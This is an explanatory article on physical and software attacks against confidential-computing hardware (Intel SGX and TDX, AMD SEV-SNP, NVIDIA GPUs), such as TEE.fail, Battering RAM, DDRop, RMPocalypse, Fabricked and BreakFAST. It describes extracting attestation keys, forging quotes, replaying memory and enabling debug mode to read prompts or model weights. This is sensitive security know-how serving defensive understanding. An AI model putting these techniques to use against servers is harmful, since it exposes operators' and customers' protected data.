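If *n* is 101 and the signature gives *h* = 20, *r* = 17 and *s* = 75, then *s* × *k* − *h* is 2,830, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 101. The private key is 12, because 17 × 12 = 204, which also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 101. The observer can now sign anything with this key.

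Intel's real one-time numbers are 256 bits long, so the program makes many more lookups, but each lookup leaks its bits in the same way. Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signing operation, whereas many earlier side-channel attacks on ECDSA recovered only a few bits of each one-time number and had to combine many signatures.

### What the attacker needs

An attacker can record memory traffic by placing an interposer between the processor and a memory module. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) did this to a machine with classic SGX in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. Classic SGX still guaranteed freshness, so matching ciphertexts was no use, but the memory addresses left the processor unencrypted. The group used only the pattern of addresses to recover most of the sensitive data that a spelling checker and an in-memory database were handling.

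Chuang and colleagues put the cost of that study at around $170,000 and their own at under $1,000, using secondhand equipment and skills that a computer hobbyist might have. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier work, because $170,000 was the purchase price of one commercial signal analyzer, and Lee and colleagues also listed two others that rented for $6,500 and $8,000 a month. Still, a cost under $1,000 no longer rules out many attackers.

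WireTap, a direct predecessor of TEE.fail, used the same principle to take a signing key from SGX on servers with DDR4, the older generation of memory. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue disclosed it on 30 September 2025. Servers with TDX use the newer and faster DDR5. On 22 October, the test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) wrote that WireTap and Battering RAM, an active-interposer attack from the same autumn, did not directly apply to DDR5 hardware or to TDX. TEE.fail became public six days later. According to CyberInsider, its researchers had already notified Intel, AMD and NVIDIA between April and August.

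TEE.fail, the newer attack, also seems to be quicker. It takes about 15 minutes, compared with under 45 for WireTap, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual.

The researchers had to change the host's operating system as well as record the memory traffic. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX and TDX, which on DDR5 means 16 separate channels, and the researchers' equipment could observe only one. Recently used data also stays in the processor's caches, where it doesn't cross the memory bus. The modified operating system placed the enclave's data in the memory the researchers could observe, pushed that data out of the caches and paused the enclave at the right moments.

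The attacker needs both physical access to the server and control of its kernel. A thief without administrator rights cannot carry out the attack, and neither can a remote intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. A dishonest operator has both kinds of access, and so does anyone who buys their own server.

### Intel's chain of keys

Intel's attestation relies on two small SGX enclaves. When a CVM or an SGX program requests attestation, the quoting enclave uses an attestation key to sign the statement, which Intel calls a quote. The provisioning certification enclave (PCE) signs that attestation key with its own key, the provisioning certification key (PCK). Intel issues a certificate for each machine's PCK. A client checks a quote by following these signatures from the quote to the attestation key, then to the PCK and then to Intel.

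Intel's machines keep the keys in main memory while the enclaves use them (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*), so an interposer can observe the resulting memory traffic. Chuang and colleagues targeted the PCE because SGX and TDX both depend on it, and they extracted its PCK.

The researchers attacked a fully updated machine. Intel's verification system gave it the highest trust level, "UpToDate", so a customer who refused outdated TCB versions would still have accepted it. According to Sakurai, attestation keys change with every TCB update. An update would therefore give the machine a new PCK, but the attacker could reattach the interposer and steal that one too.

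Someone who holds a PCK can generate an attestation key on any computer, sign it with the PCK, and use it to sign any SGX or TDX quote without an enclave. According to Ritual's essay, the researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified as UpToDate.

Suppose the law firm with the confidential contract connects to such a fake, this time presented as running on an Intel server. Its client program's checks all pass, because the stolen PCK makes the signature lead back to Intel, and the attacker has copied the expected measurement into the quote and added a hash of the nonce and their own public key. The client then encrypts the contract and sends it to the attacker's machine, which can decrypt it. A model owner who relies on the same checks before releasing the key to the weights would hand over the weights too.

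The attacker can also steal the key from a different server than the one the customer thinks they are using. After WireTap, Keysight called this "Break Once, Run Everywhere". Each Intel machine has its own key, but the verifier cannot tell whether a quote was produced with a stolen one. An operator could buy one server, extract its PCK in a private laboratory, and then run customers' work unprotected in a data centre where nobody has ever attached an interposer. An outsider with a stolen key would also have to get customers to connect to a fake server.

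Every forged quote identifies the machine that the attacker broke into, because Intel's certificate ties the PCK to an identifier for the processor it came from. A client that accepts only a fixed list of processors would reject the forgery, and some services have since adopted location checks based on this. But most clients accept any genuine processor with recent firmware. Intel can revoke a certificate, but only after somebody discovers the theft and reports it.

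### A genuine report from somebody else's GPU

NVIDIA's confidential computing failed in these tests even though the researchers never attacked an NVIDIA chip. Schambach and colleagues describe how the GPU's attestation report includes a nonce, so it proves that a real NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode has just produced it. But the report does not show which CVM the GPU is working for. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on server clusters, treats the main processor as the trust anchor in this arrangement, so the client has to assume that genuine software in the CVM requested the report from the attached GPU.

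A forged TDX quote breaks that assumption. The fake CVM can pass the client's nonce to a confidential GPU in a different computer and send that GPU's report back to the client. Both reports then pass verification, although the TDX quote is false and the GPU report describes a GPU that isn't doing the work.

Chuang and colleagues did this with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running packaged applications inside TDX. They tested two applications built on it: a host for Jupyter notebooks, which are documents in which people write and run code, and a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. A user of the language model would see a valid check, but the machine's operator could read their prompts. The researchers noted that the operator could also return incorrect output.

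Newer designs try to tie the two reports together. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) puts the GPU's report into the part of the TDX quote that the CVM can fill in, so one signature covers both. Kostal's *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026), a draft internet standard for Microsoft's Azure cloud, addresses cases where a client must verify that the CPU, the CVM and the GPUs are cryptographically bound before it releases any secrets.

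Putting the GPU report inside the CPU quote prevents anyone from swapping in a different GPU report later, as long as the signature really comes from the CPU. It does little against TEE.fail, because an attacker with a stolen PCK can write the whole quote and include any GPU report they have obtained.

A stronger design would have the GPU sign a statement identifying the CPU it is connected to. The attacker would then need a confidential GPU in the machine whose key they had stolen, which would make the fraud more expensive. But this design would not protect the prompt from an attacker who can forge the CPU's attestation, because the CVM handles the prompt before the GPU does and the attacker would control the fake CVM.

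### The services the researchers tested

Apart from dstack, the main targets were two blockchain projects, and the results differ in how far they apply to systems in real use.

BuilderNet assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars each month. It uses TDX to keep its operators from exploiting the transactions they process. An operator who could read a pending trade could front-run it, placing their own trade first to profit from the price change. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and front-run its users without detection.

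Flashbots, the research organisation that works on BuilderNet, replied that the attack did not apply to its live service. The researchers had used a non-production instance in a laboratory. The live system admits only operators in approved cloud environments and also checks their internet addresses against a list, so a forged quote would not be enough to join. The objection is fair in that nobody has shown a break of the live system. But the extra checks rely on the cloud company to keep attackers away from the hardware, because TDX alone would not stop a malicious operator with physical access.

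Secret Network runs smart contracts (programs on a blockchain) whose data is supposed to stay private. The network's computers keep a shared master key inside SGX enclaves. In the WireTap work, the researchers had joined the project's test network with a forged attestation and received the secret seed from which the network operates. For TEE.fail, they instead used the interposer to extract a private key directly from Secret Network's own enclave, which gave them the master key.

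That result required neither the PCK nor a forged quote. Even if Intel protected its own two enclaves, an attacker could still target keys in the customer's software.

The researchers also got a forged quote accepted on a test network run by Automata, whose software lets blockchain programs verify Intel attestations. Several other projects rely on that software, though some add their own admission checks.

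Blockchain projects were natural targets because many let anyone join with their own hardware, so the person with a reason to cheat already has the server at home. AI services that rent computing power from strangers have the same problem. It is less serious for customers of a large cloud, where an attacker would have to get equipment past guards and access controls, install it and retrieve the data. Ritual's essay calls such an attack "loud" because several people would know about it. That is true of an interposer installed in the cloud's own building, but nobody at the cloud would notice an attacker working on a server elsewhere.

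According to the same essay, every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already restricted who could join or began to do so afterwards.

### AMD's Ciphertext Hiding

AMD responded to attacks like CIPHERLEAKS with Ciphertext Hiding, an option that stops the hypervisor from reading a guest's ciphertext. In *SNPeek*, a response to a different side-channel study, AMD presents the feature on Zen 5 processors as the solution to ciphertext visibility.

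Chuang and colleagues tested a Zen 5 server with Ciphertext Hiding switched on. They ran the signing code of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a CVM and extracted the private signing keys. The code was constant-time, as is usually advised for avoiding side channels.

Ciphertext Hiding had worked as designed. It controls which software can read ciphertext through the memory controller, but the encryption remains deterministic and the data still crosses the same wires. An interposer reads the data from those wires, beyond the memory controller, so the feature can't block it. When Asad and colleagues write that hardware has closed the ciphertext side channel, they mean the one a hypervisor could exploit, while TEE.fail demonstrates a physical one on the newest chips. Ciphertext Hiding is still worth requiring for a customer whose main worry is a remote intruder.

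The damage on AMD was narrower than on Intel. The researchers did not report stealing AMD's attestation key, which the separate Secure Processor uses to sign reports. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail extracts the complete PCK on Intel TDX, while on SEV-SNP it brings back the older ciphertext attacks.

A signing key inside a CVM can still be very valuable to an attacker, because many servers use such a key to prove their identity at the start of an encrypted connection. A host that stole the key from an AI service's CVM could pose as that CVM to clients that had checked the genuine attestation earlier and remembered the matching public key.

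### Why an update cannot fix it

The encryption engine is built into the processor, and Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the engine through microcode, the low-level software it can update on existing chips. AMD also plans no mitigation, and both companies treat physical attacks of this kind as out of scope.

Intel's optional integrity protection does not stop TEE.fail, because the protection detects changes to memory and TEE.fail only reads it. Intel recommends the protection as a defense against attacks that redirect memory addresses.

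Processors could avoid the problem with an encryption tweak that changes on every write, as classic SGX did. But Intel gave up that design, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for a robust hardware fix. The researchers say more research is needed to develop encryption that is scalable and free of this weakness.

In the meantime, software can hide the repetition by combining secret data with a fresh random value before each write, so that the processor encrypts something different every time. *Cipherfix* applies this kind of protection to existing programs. As it describes them, the dictionary and collision attacks both rely on repeating ciphertexts, so one defence can cover both. Chuang and colleagues also recommend software countermeasures, but expect them to add substantial overhead, because the program has to do extra work each time it stores something secret. Customers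 can add these countermeasures to their own cryptographic code, but only Intel can add them to the PCE.

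## Battering RAM and DDRop: feeding the processor old or misplaced memory

TEE.fail only records the traffic between a processor and its memory. An attacker who can also interfere with that traffic doesn't need to decipher it, because the processor decrypts and uses whatever comes back. Without a guarantee of freshness, the processor accepts ciphertext saved earlier as the current value. It also decrypts ciphertext from the wrong address. The result is usually noise, because the address is part of the encryption, but noise was enough for one attack on TDX.

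*CacheWarp*, an earlier attack on SEV-SNP, used software alone to make a CVM work with old data. The host interrupted the CVM at a chosen moment and made the processor discard recent changes in its cache before they reached memory, so the CVM resumed with the old values. AMD later issued a microcode update against the attack.

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and their partners have since attacked the memory itself in laboratory tests, with BadRAM in December 2024, Battering RAM in September 2025 and DDRop in September 2026.

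### What replaced the old memory checks

Intel understood the risk when it gave up freshness on its servers. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), which Intel first published in 2021, lists the attacks that classic SGX's memory checks had prevented. One is aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so that a write to an unprotected address changes protected data. Another is tampering with a memory module's settings so that writes don't change the stored data. DDRop uses a circuit board to much the same effect.

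Without the old checks, the new design needed another way to stop hostile software from doing these things. Server memory has spare bits for error correction, and Intel uses one of them to mark data that an enclave wrote. Ordinary software that reads marked data gets a fixed value. When an enclave reads data without the mark, the processor treats this as an attack and switches SGX off.

The mark does not help when both addresses belong to enclaves, because both carry it. Johnson and colleagues write that they could not add hardware to detect this kind of alias while the machine runs. Instead, trusted firmware tests the protected memory for overlaps each time the machine starts. They claim neither integrity nor replay protection for the new design against someone with access to the hardware.

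### BadRAM: a module that misreports its size

Every memory module carries a small chip that tells the computer how large the module is. BadRAM changes the data on that chip so that the module appears larger than it is. The processor then uses extra addresses that have no memory of their own and lead to memory that already has an address. AMD's bookkeeping table lists the two addresses as separate places, so it stops the host from writing through the one that belongs to a CVM but allows writes through the other.

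Asad and colleagues explain that the same table protects the encrypted record in which the Secure Processor keeps each CVM's measurement. Host software normally cannot change this record, but it can do so through an alias. BadRAM used aliases to forge SEV-SNP attestation reports.

AMD's December 2024 bulletin, *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, lists the third and fourth generations of its EPYC server processors as affected and rates the flaw's severity 5.3 out of 10. New firmware searches for aliases after every reset. The attestation report shows whether the search finished without finding any, so a customer can refuse a machine that has not passed. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers confirmed that the update solves the problem. Intel's TDX and the server version of its SGX already ran such a check, so the attack did not work on them.

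AMD's bulletin gives two routes to BadRAM besides the physical attack usually described. An intruder with full control of the operating system could change the memory module's size data if the module does not lock it, and so could someone who controls the server's firmware updates. A related attack on Windows suggests that the software route is practical. In August 2026, according to the University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access*, researchers wrote a script that aliases a computer's memory, reboots it and disables its antivirus program without any action by the user. They attacked a Windows security feature, not a TEE, but a customer worried only about remote intruders still has reason to insist on AMD's alias check, and operators should buy modules that lock their size data.

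### Battering RAM: honest until the check is over

A check at start-up cannot detect memory that starts misbehaving later. De Meulemeester and colleagues raised this as an open question when they presented BadRAM in May 2025. That September, KU Leuven researchers and partners in Britain showed that an attacker could exploit this limitation.

Battering RAM uses an interposer, a circuit board costing about $50 that sits between the processor and a DDR4 memory module. While the machine starts, the board passes everything through unchanged, so the firmware finds no aliases. According to the researchers' website, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025), flipping a switch later makes the board redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The attacker can then corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents.

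The damage was greatest on SGX, where all the enclaves on a machine share one encryption key and the processor keeps them apart with access rules. Ciphertext saved from a victim's enclave therefore decrypts correctly for an attacker's enclave that later occupies the same address. Intel acknowledges that Battering RAM let attackers read and write arbitrary SGX memory, and that they could use it to target attestation keys.

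That shortcut does not work on SEV-SNP, because AMD gives each CVM its own key. The researchers still bypassed attestation on AMD servers with current firmware that included the BadRAM fix. The alias result in the attestation report does not warn the customer, because the check ran when there were no aliases to find. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) announces no mitigation.

Intel recommends defending against aliasing with its optional cryptographic integrity mode, which is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models. Those chips use DDR5, but Battering RAM works on DDR4, so the owner of a vulnerable server would have to buy a new one to follow Intel's advice.

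KU Leuven announced that an attacker with access to the motherboard could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. This seems true of the software, but the board used in the attack stays in the memory slot, where an inspection could find it.

Battering RAM did not break TDX, which runs on machines with DDR5 memory. DDR5 sends commands to the memory in a different format, which makes aliasing, the redirection of addresses, impractical. In its note on Battering RAM, Intel also thanks Jethro Beekman and Raoul Strackx of Fortanix, a confidential computing company, for describing a different possible attack, in which an interposer replays old data. Intel recommended its integrity mode against aliasing but offered no defence against replay.

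### DDRop: writes that never arrive

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, found a way to replay old data on DDR5 without redirecting anything. Their interposer causes the memory module to reject a write as faulty and blocks the error report. The old value stays in memory, and the processor gets no sign that the write failed.

The attacker needs control of the host's hypervisor and start-up firmware, and must visit the machine once, for a few minutes, to install the board. After that, the attack runs entirely in software. The interposer works at full memory speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers, such as the one used in TEE.fail, were bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

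The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) puts the cost of the attack at under $200. That figure excludes research and assembly labour, but later attackers would not have to repeat the research. The same report describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system, since earlier attacks had only read data from it.

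Most dropped writes would probably just crash the CVM. The researchers looked for one that would give them control of the machine, and found it in how TDX sets up page tables.

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor writes each guest's nested page table. Under TDX, trusted Intel firmware called the TDX module keeps a table for each CVM and encrypts it with that CVM's key. The hypervisor can offer a page of memory to extend the table, but it cannot write the entries.

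When the TDX module receives a new page for a page table, it first fills the page with empty entries, because the page may still contain data from an earlier use. DDRop drops those writes. If the attacker has started their own CVM and left suitable data in the page beforehand, that data stays there. The data decrypts correctly because the CVM's memory and its page table use the same key, and the processor then treats it as a page table. This lets the attacker's CVM map its own memory onto any physical address in the server, including those of other CVMs. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time.

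### Two ways to use a false page table

In the first case study, the attack lets the host inspect a victim's CVM. TDX has a debug mode that lets the hypervisor read and write a CVM's memory through an official interface. In production, a flag in the CVM's control record keeps debug mode off.

The attacker's CVM uses its false page table to overwrite the part of the victim's record that contains the flag. It cannot choose the new value, because it writes with its own key and the TDX module reads the record with the victim's key, which turns the data into random noise. But the flag is a single bit, so each attempt has a 50% chance of setting it. If the attempts are independent, at least one in five attempts succeeds about 97% of the time.

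Once debug mode is on, the hypervisor copies the victim's memory in plain text. It then restores the original ciphertext of the control record, which still decrypts correctly. The victim keeps running and its attestation looks the same, so checking that debugging is off, as the law firm's client program does before it sends the contract, offers no protection against this attack. On an AI server, the copied memory could include prompts on their way to the GPU and the model's weights while the CVM is loading them.

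In the second case study, the attacker needs no victim's CVM and instead starts a rogue one with a backdoor in it. The TDX module measures the software at launch and stores the result in the rogue CVM's control record, which it encrypts with that CVM's own key. This time the attacker can write exactly what they want, so they replace the measurement with that of a program customers trust. When the rogue CVM requests an attestation report, the TDX module issues a valid one with the false measurement. A client would accept the report and send its secrets to the backdoored machine.

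In this forgery, unlike TEE.fail's, the attacker steals no key and the report correctly names the machine it came from. Some services have responded to stolen keys by accepting only processors in approved data centres, but a machine with an interposer inside such a data centre would still be accepted. However, the false report has to come from a machine that contains the interposer, whereas a stolen attestation key works on any computer.

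### TDX's two integrity modes

The default mode, logical integrity, relies on an ownership mark like the one in SGX. The mark distinguishes protected data from data written by ordinary software, but it does not identify which CVM wrote the protected data, so it remains valid when the attacker's CVM overwrites a victim's control record.

TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode adds a 28-bit tag to the data. According to *TME-Box* (2024), each tag covers 64 bytes of memory, and a mismatch makes the processor either return a fixed pattern or raise an error. This defeats the debug attack because data written by the attacker's CVM carries a tag made with the attacker's key, so it fails the check when the TDX module reads it with the victim's key. The researchers demonstrated direct reading of a victim's memory only in the default mode.

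The forged measurement works in both modes. That attack happens entirely under the rogue CVM's own key, so all the tags are valid. The leftover data in the page table also passes because its old tag was never overwritten and still matches.

The "yes" for TDX's integrity in the BadRAM researchers' comparison of TEEs therefore holds only where the operator has turned on cryptographic integrity. Customers who depend on TDX should ask their cloud provider which mode it uses. In the default mode, a host with an interposer can read their data, and even with cryptographic integrity on, customers can't be sure that a TDX attestation describes the software they are talking to.

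### What the attacks achieved on each system

Both DDRop case studies were on TDX. The researchers also list AMD's SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX as affected, but their claim about SEV-SNP is weaker. They write that DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines on SEV-SNP, but mention forged attestation only for TDX.

| | BadRAM | Battering RAM | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Module misreports its size | Board redirects addresses after start-up | Board discards writes |
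| Memory | DDR4 and DDR5 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Cost of equipment | About $10 | About $50 | Under $200 |
| SGX (server version) | Start-up check blocks it | Attacker reads and changes enclave memory | Affected |
| SEV-SNP | Attacker forges attestation | Attacker bypasses attestation despite current firmware | Attacker can interfere with CVMs |
| TDX | Start-up check blocks it | Does not apply | Attacker reads a victim's memory and forges a measurement |
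| Defence | AMD firmware update | None planned for AMD; integrity mode only on newer Intel chips | Cryptographic integrity stops part of it on TDX |

### Getting the board into the server

De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest three ways to gain access. A technician, administrator or contractor could install the interposer during ordinary work on the racks. Someone in the supply chain could plant it, or swap in a modified memory module, before the server reaches the data centre. A government could use the law to compel access.

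SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD did not appear concerned about Battering RAM because it needs physical access. Data centres have guards, locked racks and cameras, so arguably nobody is likely to get a circuit board in unnoticed.

The argument is fairly strong if the attacker is a lone technician. The technician would have to open the right server without attracting attention and control its hypervisor. A large company can give physical access and hypervisor control to different people. The board must also stay in place throughout the attack.

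The argument is much weaker for the other two routes. A modified module arrives with a normal delivery, and the staff install it themselves. If a court or an intelligence service compels the operator to cooperate, the guards are no obstacle, because they work for the operator. Such an attacker also needs only one server with an interposer, because the host decides where each CVM runs and could move a chosen customer to that server.

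DDRop also makes it harder to say what counts as a physical attack. Asad and colleagues say a SEV-SNP customer need not trust technicians who can touch hardware that is not running. They put attacks on the memory bus out of scope because, they argue, these require possession of the running machine. But a technician can install DDRop's interposer in a few minutes, presumably with the power off, and the rest of the attack happens in software. Someone the design is supposed to guard against can therefore set up an attack that it leaves out of scope.

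Customers cannot check memory slots remotely, so those who fear the operator, or a government with power over it, need a processor that can detect stale memory.

### Designs that would restore freshness

Tags alone cannot stop replay, because an old tag still matches its old data. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) explains the established remedy, an integrity tree, which classic SGX had. Each tag or counter in the tree covers several on the level below, up to a single root that never leaves the processor chip. An attacker who restores old data and its tag creates a mismatch one level up. Restoring that level too only moves the mismatch higher, until it reaches the root, which the attacker cannot change. A dropped write also causes a mismatch, because the tree has been updated but the data in memory is still old.

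The tree adds memory traffic because the processor may have to fetch a value from every level to check one piece of data. Johnson and colleagues state that each added level in Intel's old design multiplied the protected memory by eight. By that rule, going from the 128 MB of classic SGX to one terabyte, 8,192 times as much, would take five more levels. The processor can avoid many of these fetches by caching recently used parts of the tree. Intel considered such techniques but still removed the tree, leaving only a small delay for encryption.

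*SecDDR* (2022) proposes a lower-overhead approach that protects the connection between the processor and the memory module. As on NVIDIA's encrypted link between the CVM and the GPU, both ends can count the messages and so detect a missing or repeated one. Intel already uses this kind of protection in the same servers, on the link between processors, which an attacker could tap. Johnson and colleagues describe encryption for SGX data on that link with integrity and replay protection.

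Memory modules are a harder case because an ordinary module does no cryptography. It would need its own keys and some added logic, and the processor would have to authenticate it, or an attacker could swap in a different one. *SecDDR* points out that even if the tags are encrypted, an attacker can still tamper with the address of a write. The new value then lands in the wrong place, and the old one remains where the processor will look for it. So the protection has to cover commands and addresses as well as data.

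A manufacturer could also put the memory inside the processor's package, where nobody can insert a board. NVIDIA's H100 does this with its high-bandwidth memory. In their talk on BadRAM, De Meulemeester and colleagues named integrated memory and strong cryptography as the two principled countermeasures. They noted that Intel, AMD and Arm had all abandoned strong cryptography, and that integrated memory is inflexible and limited in size. A cloud operator cannot add memory to a sealed package when customers need more, as it can with ordinary modules in a server.

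## Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior: a host that misconfigures AMD's chip

An interposer attack requires someone to fit a circuit board to the server. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published five laboratory attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that a host can carry out with software, although two also use an ordinary expansion card. SEV-SNP is designed to stop a host with full control of the software, so AMD could not treat these attacks as out of scope, as it did TEE.fail and Battering RAM.

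The attacks interfere with the small processor that sets up SEV-SNP and with the table that protects a CVM's memory from the hypervisor, without breaking AMD's encryption.

### The processor AMD trusts and the table it fills in

The AMD Secure Processor, which generates each CVM's encryption key and signs its attestation reports, is also called the Platform Security Processor (PSP). *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, describes it as the root of trust on AMD's platforms, meaning every other guarantee depends on it. The PSP starts before the main cores and runs only firmware that AMD has signed. Because the host controls the main cores, the hypervisor has to send the PSP a request to create a CVM, end one or obtain an attestation report.

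AMD's ownership table, which BadRAM bypassed, is called the Reverse Map Table (RMP). It is an inverted page table that maps each physical page of memory to its owner. Matsushita and Kourai (2026) explain that AMD lets the untrusted hypervisor manage the ordinary page tables and uses the RMP to check the result. They contrast this with a RISC-V design in which trusted software guarantees that addresses map to the right memory. If the RMP itself is wrong, no other mechanism on an AMD server detects a false page table.

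The whole machine has only one RMP, according to an AMD statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025). The table can be large, so it sits in main memory with the data it protects. Some of its entries cover the table's own pages and make the processor block the hypervisor's writes to them. This protection works only once the table is complete, so the table cannot protect itself while it is being filled, a problem that *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) calls a catch-22. To solve this, AMD has the PSP fill in the table while other hardware keeps the main cores away from it.

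### The page that all five attacks change

The guest context page is the record that holds a CVM's measurement, which BadRAM could alter, and the setting that allows or forbids debugging. The PSP encrypts the page with a key it generates each time the server starts, but Schlüter and colleagues found that no cryptographic check would detect a change to it. Only the RMP stops the hypervisor from overwriting the page. A host that gets past the RMP can use this page in two ways.

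It can turn on debugging in a customer's CVM after the customer has checked that debugging is off. The PSP then decrypts the CVM's memory and encrypts new data into it at the hypervisor's request. As in DDRop's attack on TDX, the host repeatedly scrambles the encrypted block that contains the setting until debugging happens to come on.

The host can also forge a measurement. It starts the genuine software and saves the encrypted measurement from that CVM's page. Then it starts a version with a backdoor, places the new CVM's page at the same memory address, and copies the saved ciphertext over the new CVM's measurement. AMD's encryption is deterministic and the key stays the same until the next restart, so the copied data decrypts correctly. The PSP calculates the measurement only at launch, so it signs a report that describes the genuine software.

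The five attacks differ in how the host gets to write to this page.

### A network that the host helps to configure

AMD has built its Zen processors, introduced in 2017, from several small pieces of silicon, because a single large piece is harder to manufacture without defects. A network called Infinity Fabric connects the pieces. It has two parts, according to XCA, the researchers' website for most of this series. The data fabric carries reads and writes between the cores, the memory and the devices. The control fabric gives access to the settings of every component on the chip, including those of the data fabric. The PSP's writes to the RMP have to cross this network.

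The network needs routing settings that match each server, because servers differ in how much memory they have and which devices are plugged in, and each device needs its own range of addresses. The motherboard's manufacturer knows the layout, so its start-up firmware, the BIOS (UEFI in its modern form), sets part of the routing every time the machine starts.

This arrangement made sense while everybody trusted the BIOS and the hypervisor. Under SEV-SNP, both belong to the cloud operator and AMD's documentation classes them as untrusted, but they can still configure the network. AMD lets the motherboard's manufacturer set certain routes almost freely and relies on the PSP to check the result before it switches SEV-SNP on.

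### RMPocalypse: a write that waits in the cache

The earliest of the five attacks, from October 2025, exploits the processor's caches rather than the network's settings. While the PSP fills in the RMP, the memory controller blocks the main cores from accessing the table. But a core normally writes to its cache first, and the change reaches memory later. According to the *RMPocalypse* website (2025), the hypervisor can therefore prepare a change to the table in a cache and leave it there while the PSP works.

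When the PSP has finished, the memory controller lifts its barrier and the processor begins to enforce the RMP. The processor applies the RMP's rules when a core writes to its cache, so it doesn't check the hypervisor's change, which is already there. The barrier that would have stopped the change from reaching memory is also gone. The hypervisor then flushes the cache, which writes the change to the finished RMP.

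A single eight-byte write is enough if it hits the entry that protects the table itself, because the hypervisor can then edit all the other entries. According to slides from the researchers' Black Hat talk (2025), the attack failed when they marked the memory as uncacheable, which suggested that the caches were involved.

The host needs only to control the hypervisor. The researchers report that the attack works every time on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, the only generations that support SEV-SNP. They forged attestation reports, turned on debugging, read and changed a CVM's memory, and restored old register contents. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* reports that the flaw is rated 6.0 out of 10 for severity and described as a race condition. The malicious write always succeeds, so the attack does not need the lucky timing that term usually implies.

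### Fabricked: writes that vanish

The data fabric has separate routing rules for addresses that lead to memory and addresses that lead to devices. Schlüter and colleagues checked which of these rules a hostile host could change and found that the memory rules were write-protected at every stage, probably because the PSP sets and locks them before the main cores start.

The device rules were less secure. The BIOS sets them and is then supposed to request that the PSP lock them. The researchers altered a test server's BIOS so that it never requested the lock. The PSP did not check whether the rules were locked, so SEV-SNP started normally even though the hypervisor could still redirect traffic.

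SEV-SNP keeps nothing important on a device, so this should have been harmless. The researchers tested how far the device rules reached. They first sent traffic meant for a USB controller to the wrong part of the chip and read back only blank values, which showed that their changes took effect. Next they placed a device rule over an address in ordinary memory. A main core still read the correct data, because the on-chip network followed the memory rules for that core. But when a network card tried to use memory, the hardware that looks up the card's permissions in the RMP received blank values, because the on-chip network had applied the device rules first. The PSP connects to the on-chip network in the same way as the card.

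In the attack, the host places a device rule over the RMP's addresses just before the PSP fills in the table. The PSP's writes then go to a location where no device responds, and the network discards them without an error. SEV-SNP still starts successfully, but the table in memory contains whatever the hypervisor put there beforehand. The host then removes the false rule and continues as normal.

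AMD had anticipated something similar. The PSP maps which addresses belong to memory and which to devices, and it does not allow the RMP to be placed on a device. But the attack changes the routes after the PSP has built this map. The researchers could not tell why the network applies device rules to the PSP's memory traffic. The cause could be a hardware bug, a deliberate design choice, or the loss of a signal that marks the traffic as meant for memory.

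The researchers tested a Zen 5 chip, the EPYC 9135, but not Zen 3 or Zen 4, for which they had no suitable motherboard. In 1,006 runs, the host turned on debugging after an average of 1.97 attempts, close to the two expected if each attempt had a 50% chance of success. Each run took 1.59 milliseconds on average. Forging the measurement worked every time. The host needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, but no physical access.

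### BreakFAST: the security processor as a confused deputy

Fabricked makes the PSP's writes disappear. *BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, goes further by letting the attacker choose where the writes land and what they contain.

An AMD chip has small built-in units, such as the one that manages power. Each has its own block of settings, and the hypervisor can choose the address where that block appears. The researchers could read the settings from a main core, but many of their attempts to change them had no effect. AMD's source code suggested that the units might be ignoring the hypervisor because it lacked the necessary privilege. Requests on the network have trust levels from 0 to 7. The PSP has level 0, the highest, and the hypervisor has level 7.

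To test this, the researchers needed the PSP to make the change, so they used debug mode. A CVM's owner is allowed to turn on debugging, so the host can start a dummy CVM of its own with debugging on. It then moves a unit's block of settings on top of the dummy's memory and asks the PSP to write data there. The PSP checks the request and accepts it, since the host may debug its own CVM. But the network delivers the data to the unit instead, with the PSP's privilege.

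This is called a confused deputy attack, in which someone who lacks authority tricks a program into using its authority for them. Some of the PSP's writes crashed the chip, although identical writes from a main core had done nothing. This was good evidence that the PSP's writes were reaching the settings.

An undocumented unit called FASTREG made the attack serious. The researchers compared its contents with known data and worked out that it was a movable window onto the control fabric. A host that can move this window with the PSP's privilege can change settings throughout the chip. The researchers kept to settings that AMD's published code explains, because others might control voltages, and changing them could damage the processor.

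On a server with SEV-SNP, the IOMMU checks the RMP before it lets a device access memory. The researchers switched that check off and then used a graphics card, a GeForce RTX 3080, to overwrite a victim's guest context page. The RMP remained intact, and the main cores still enforced it.

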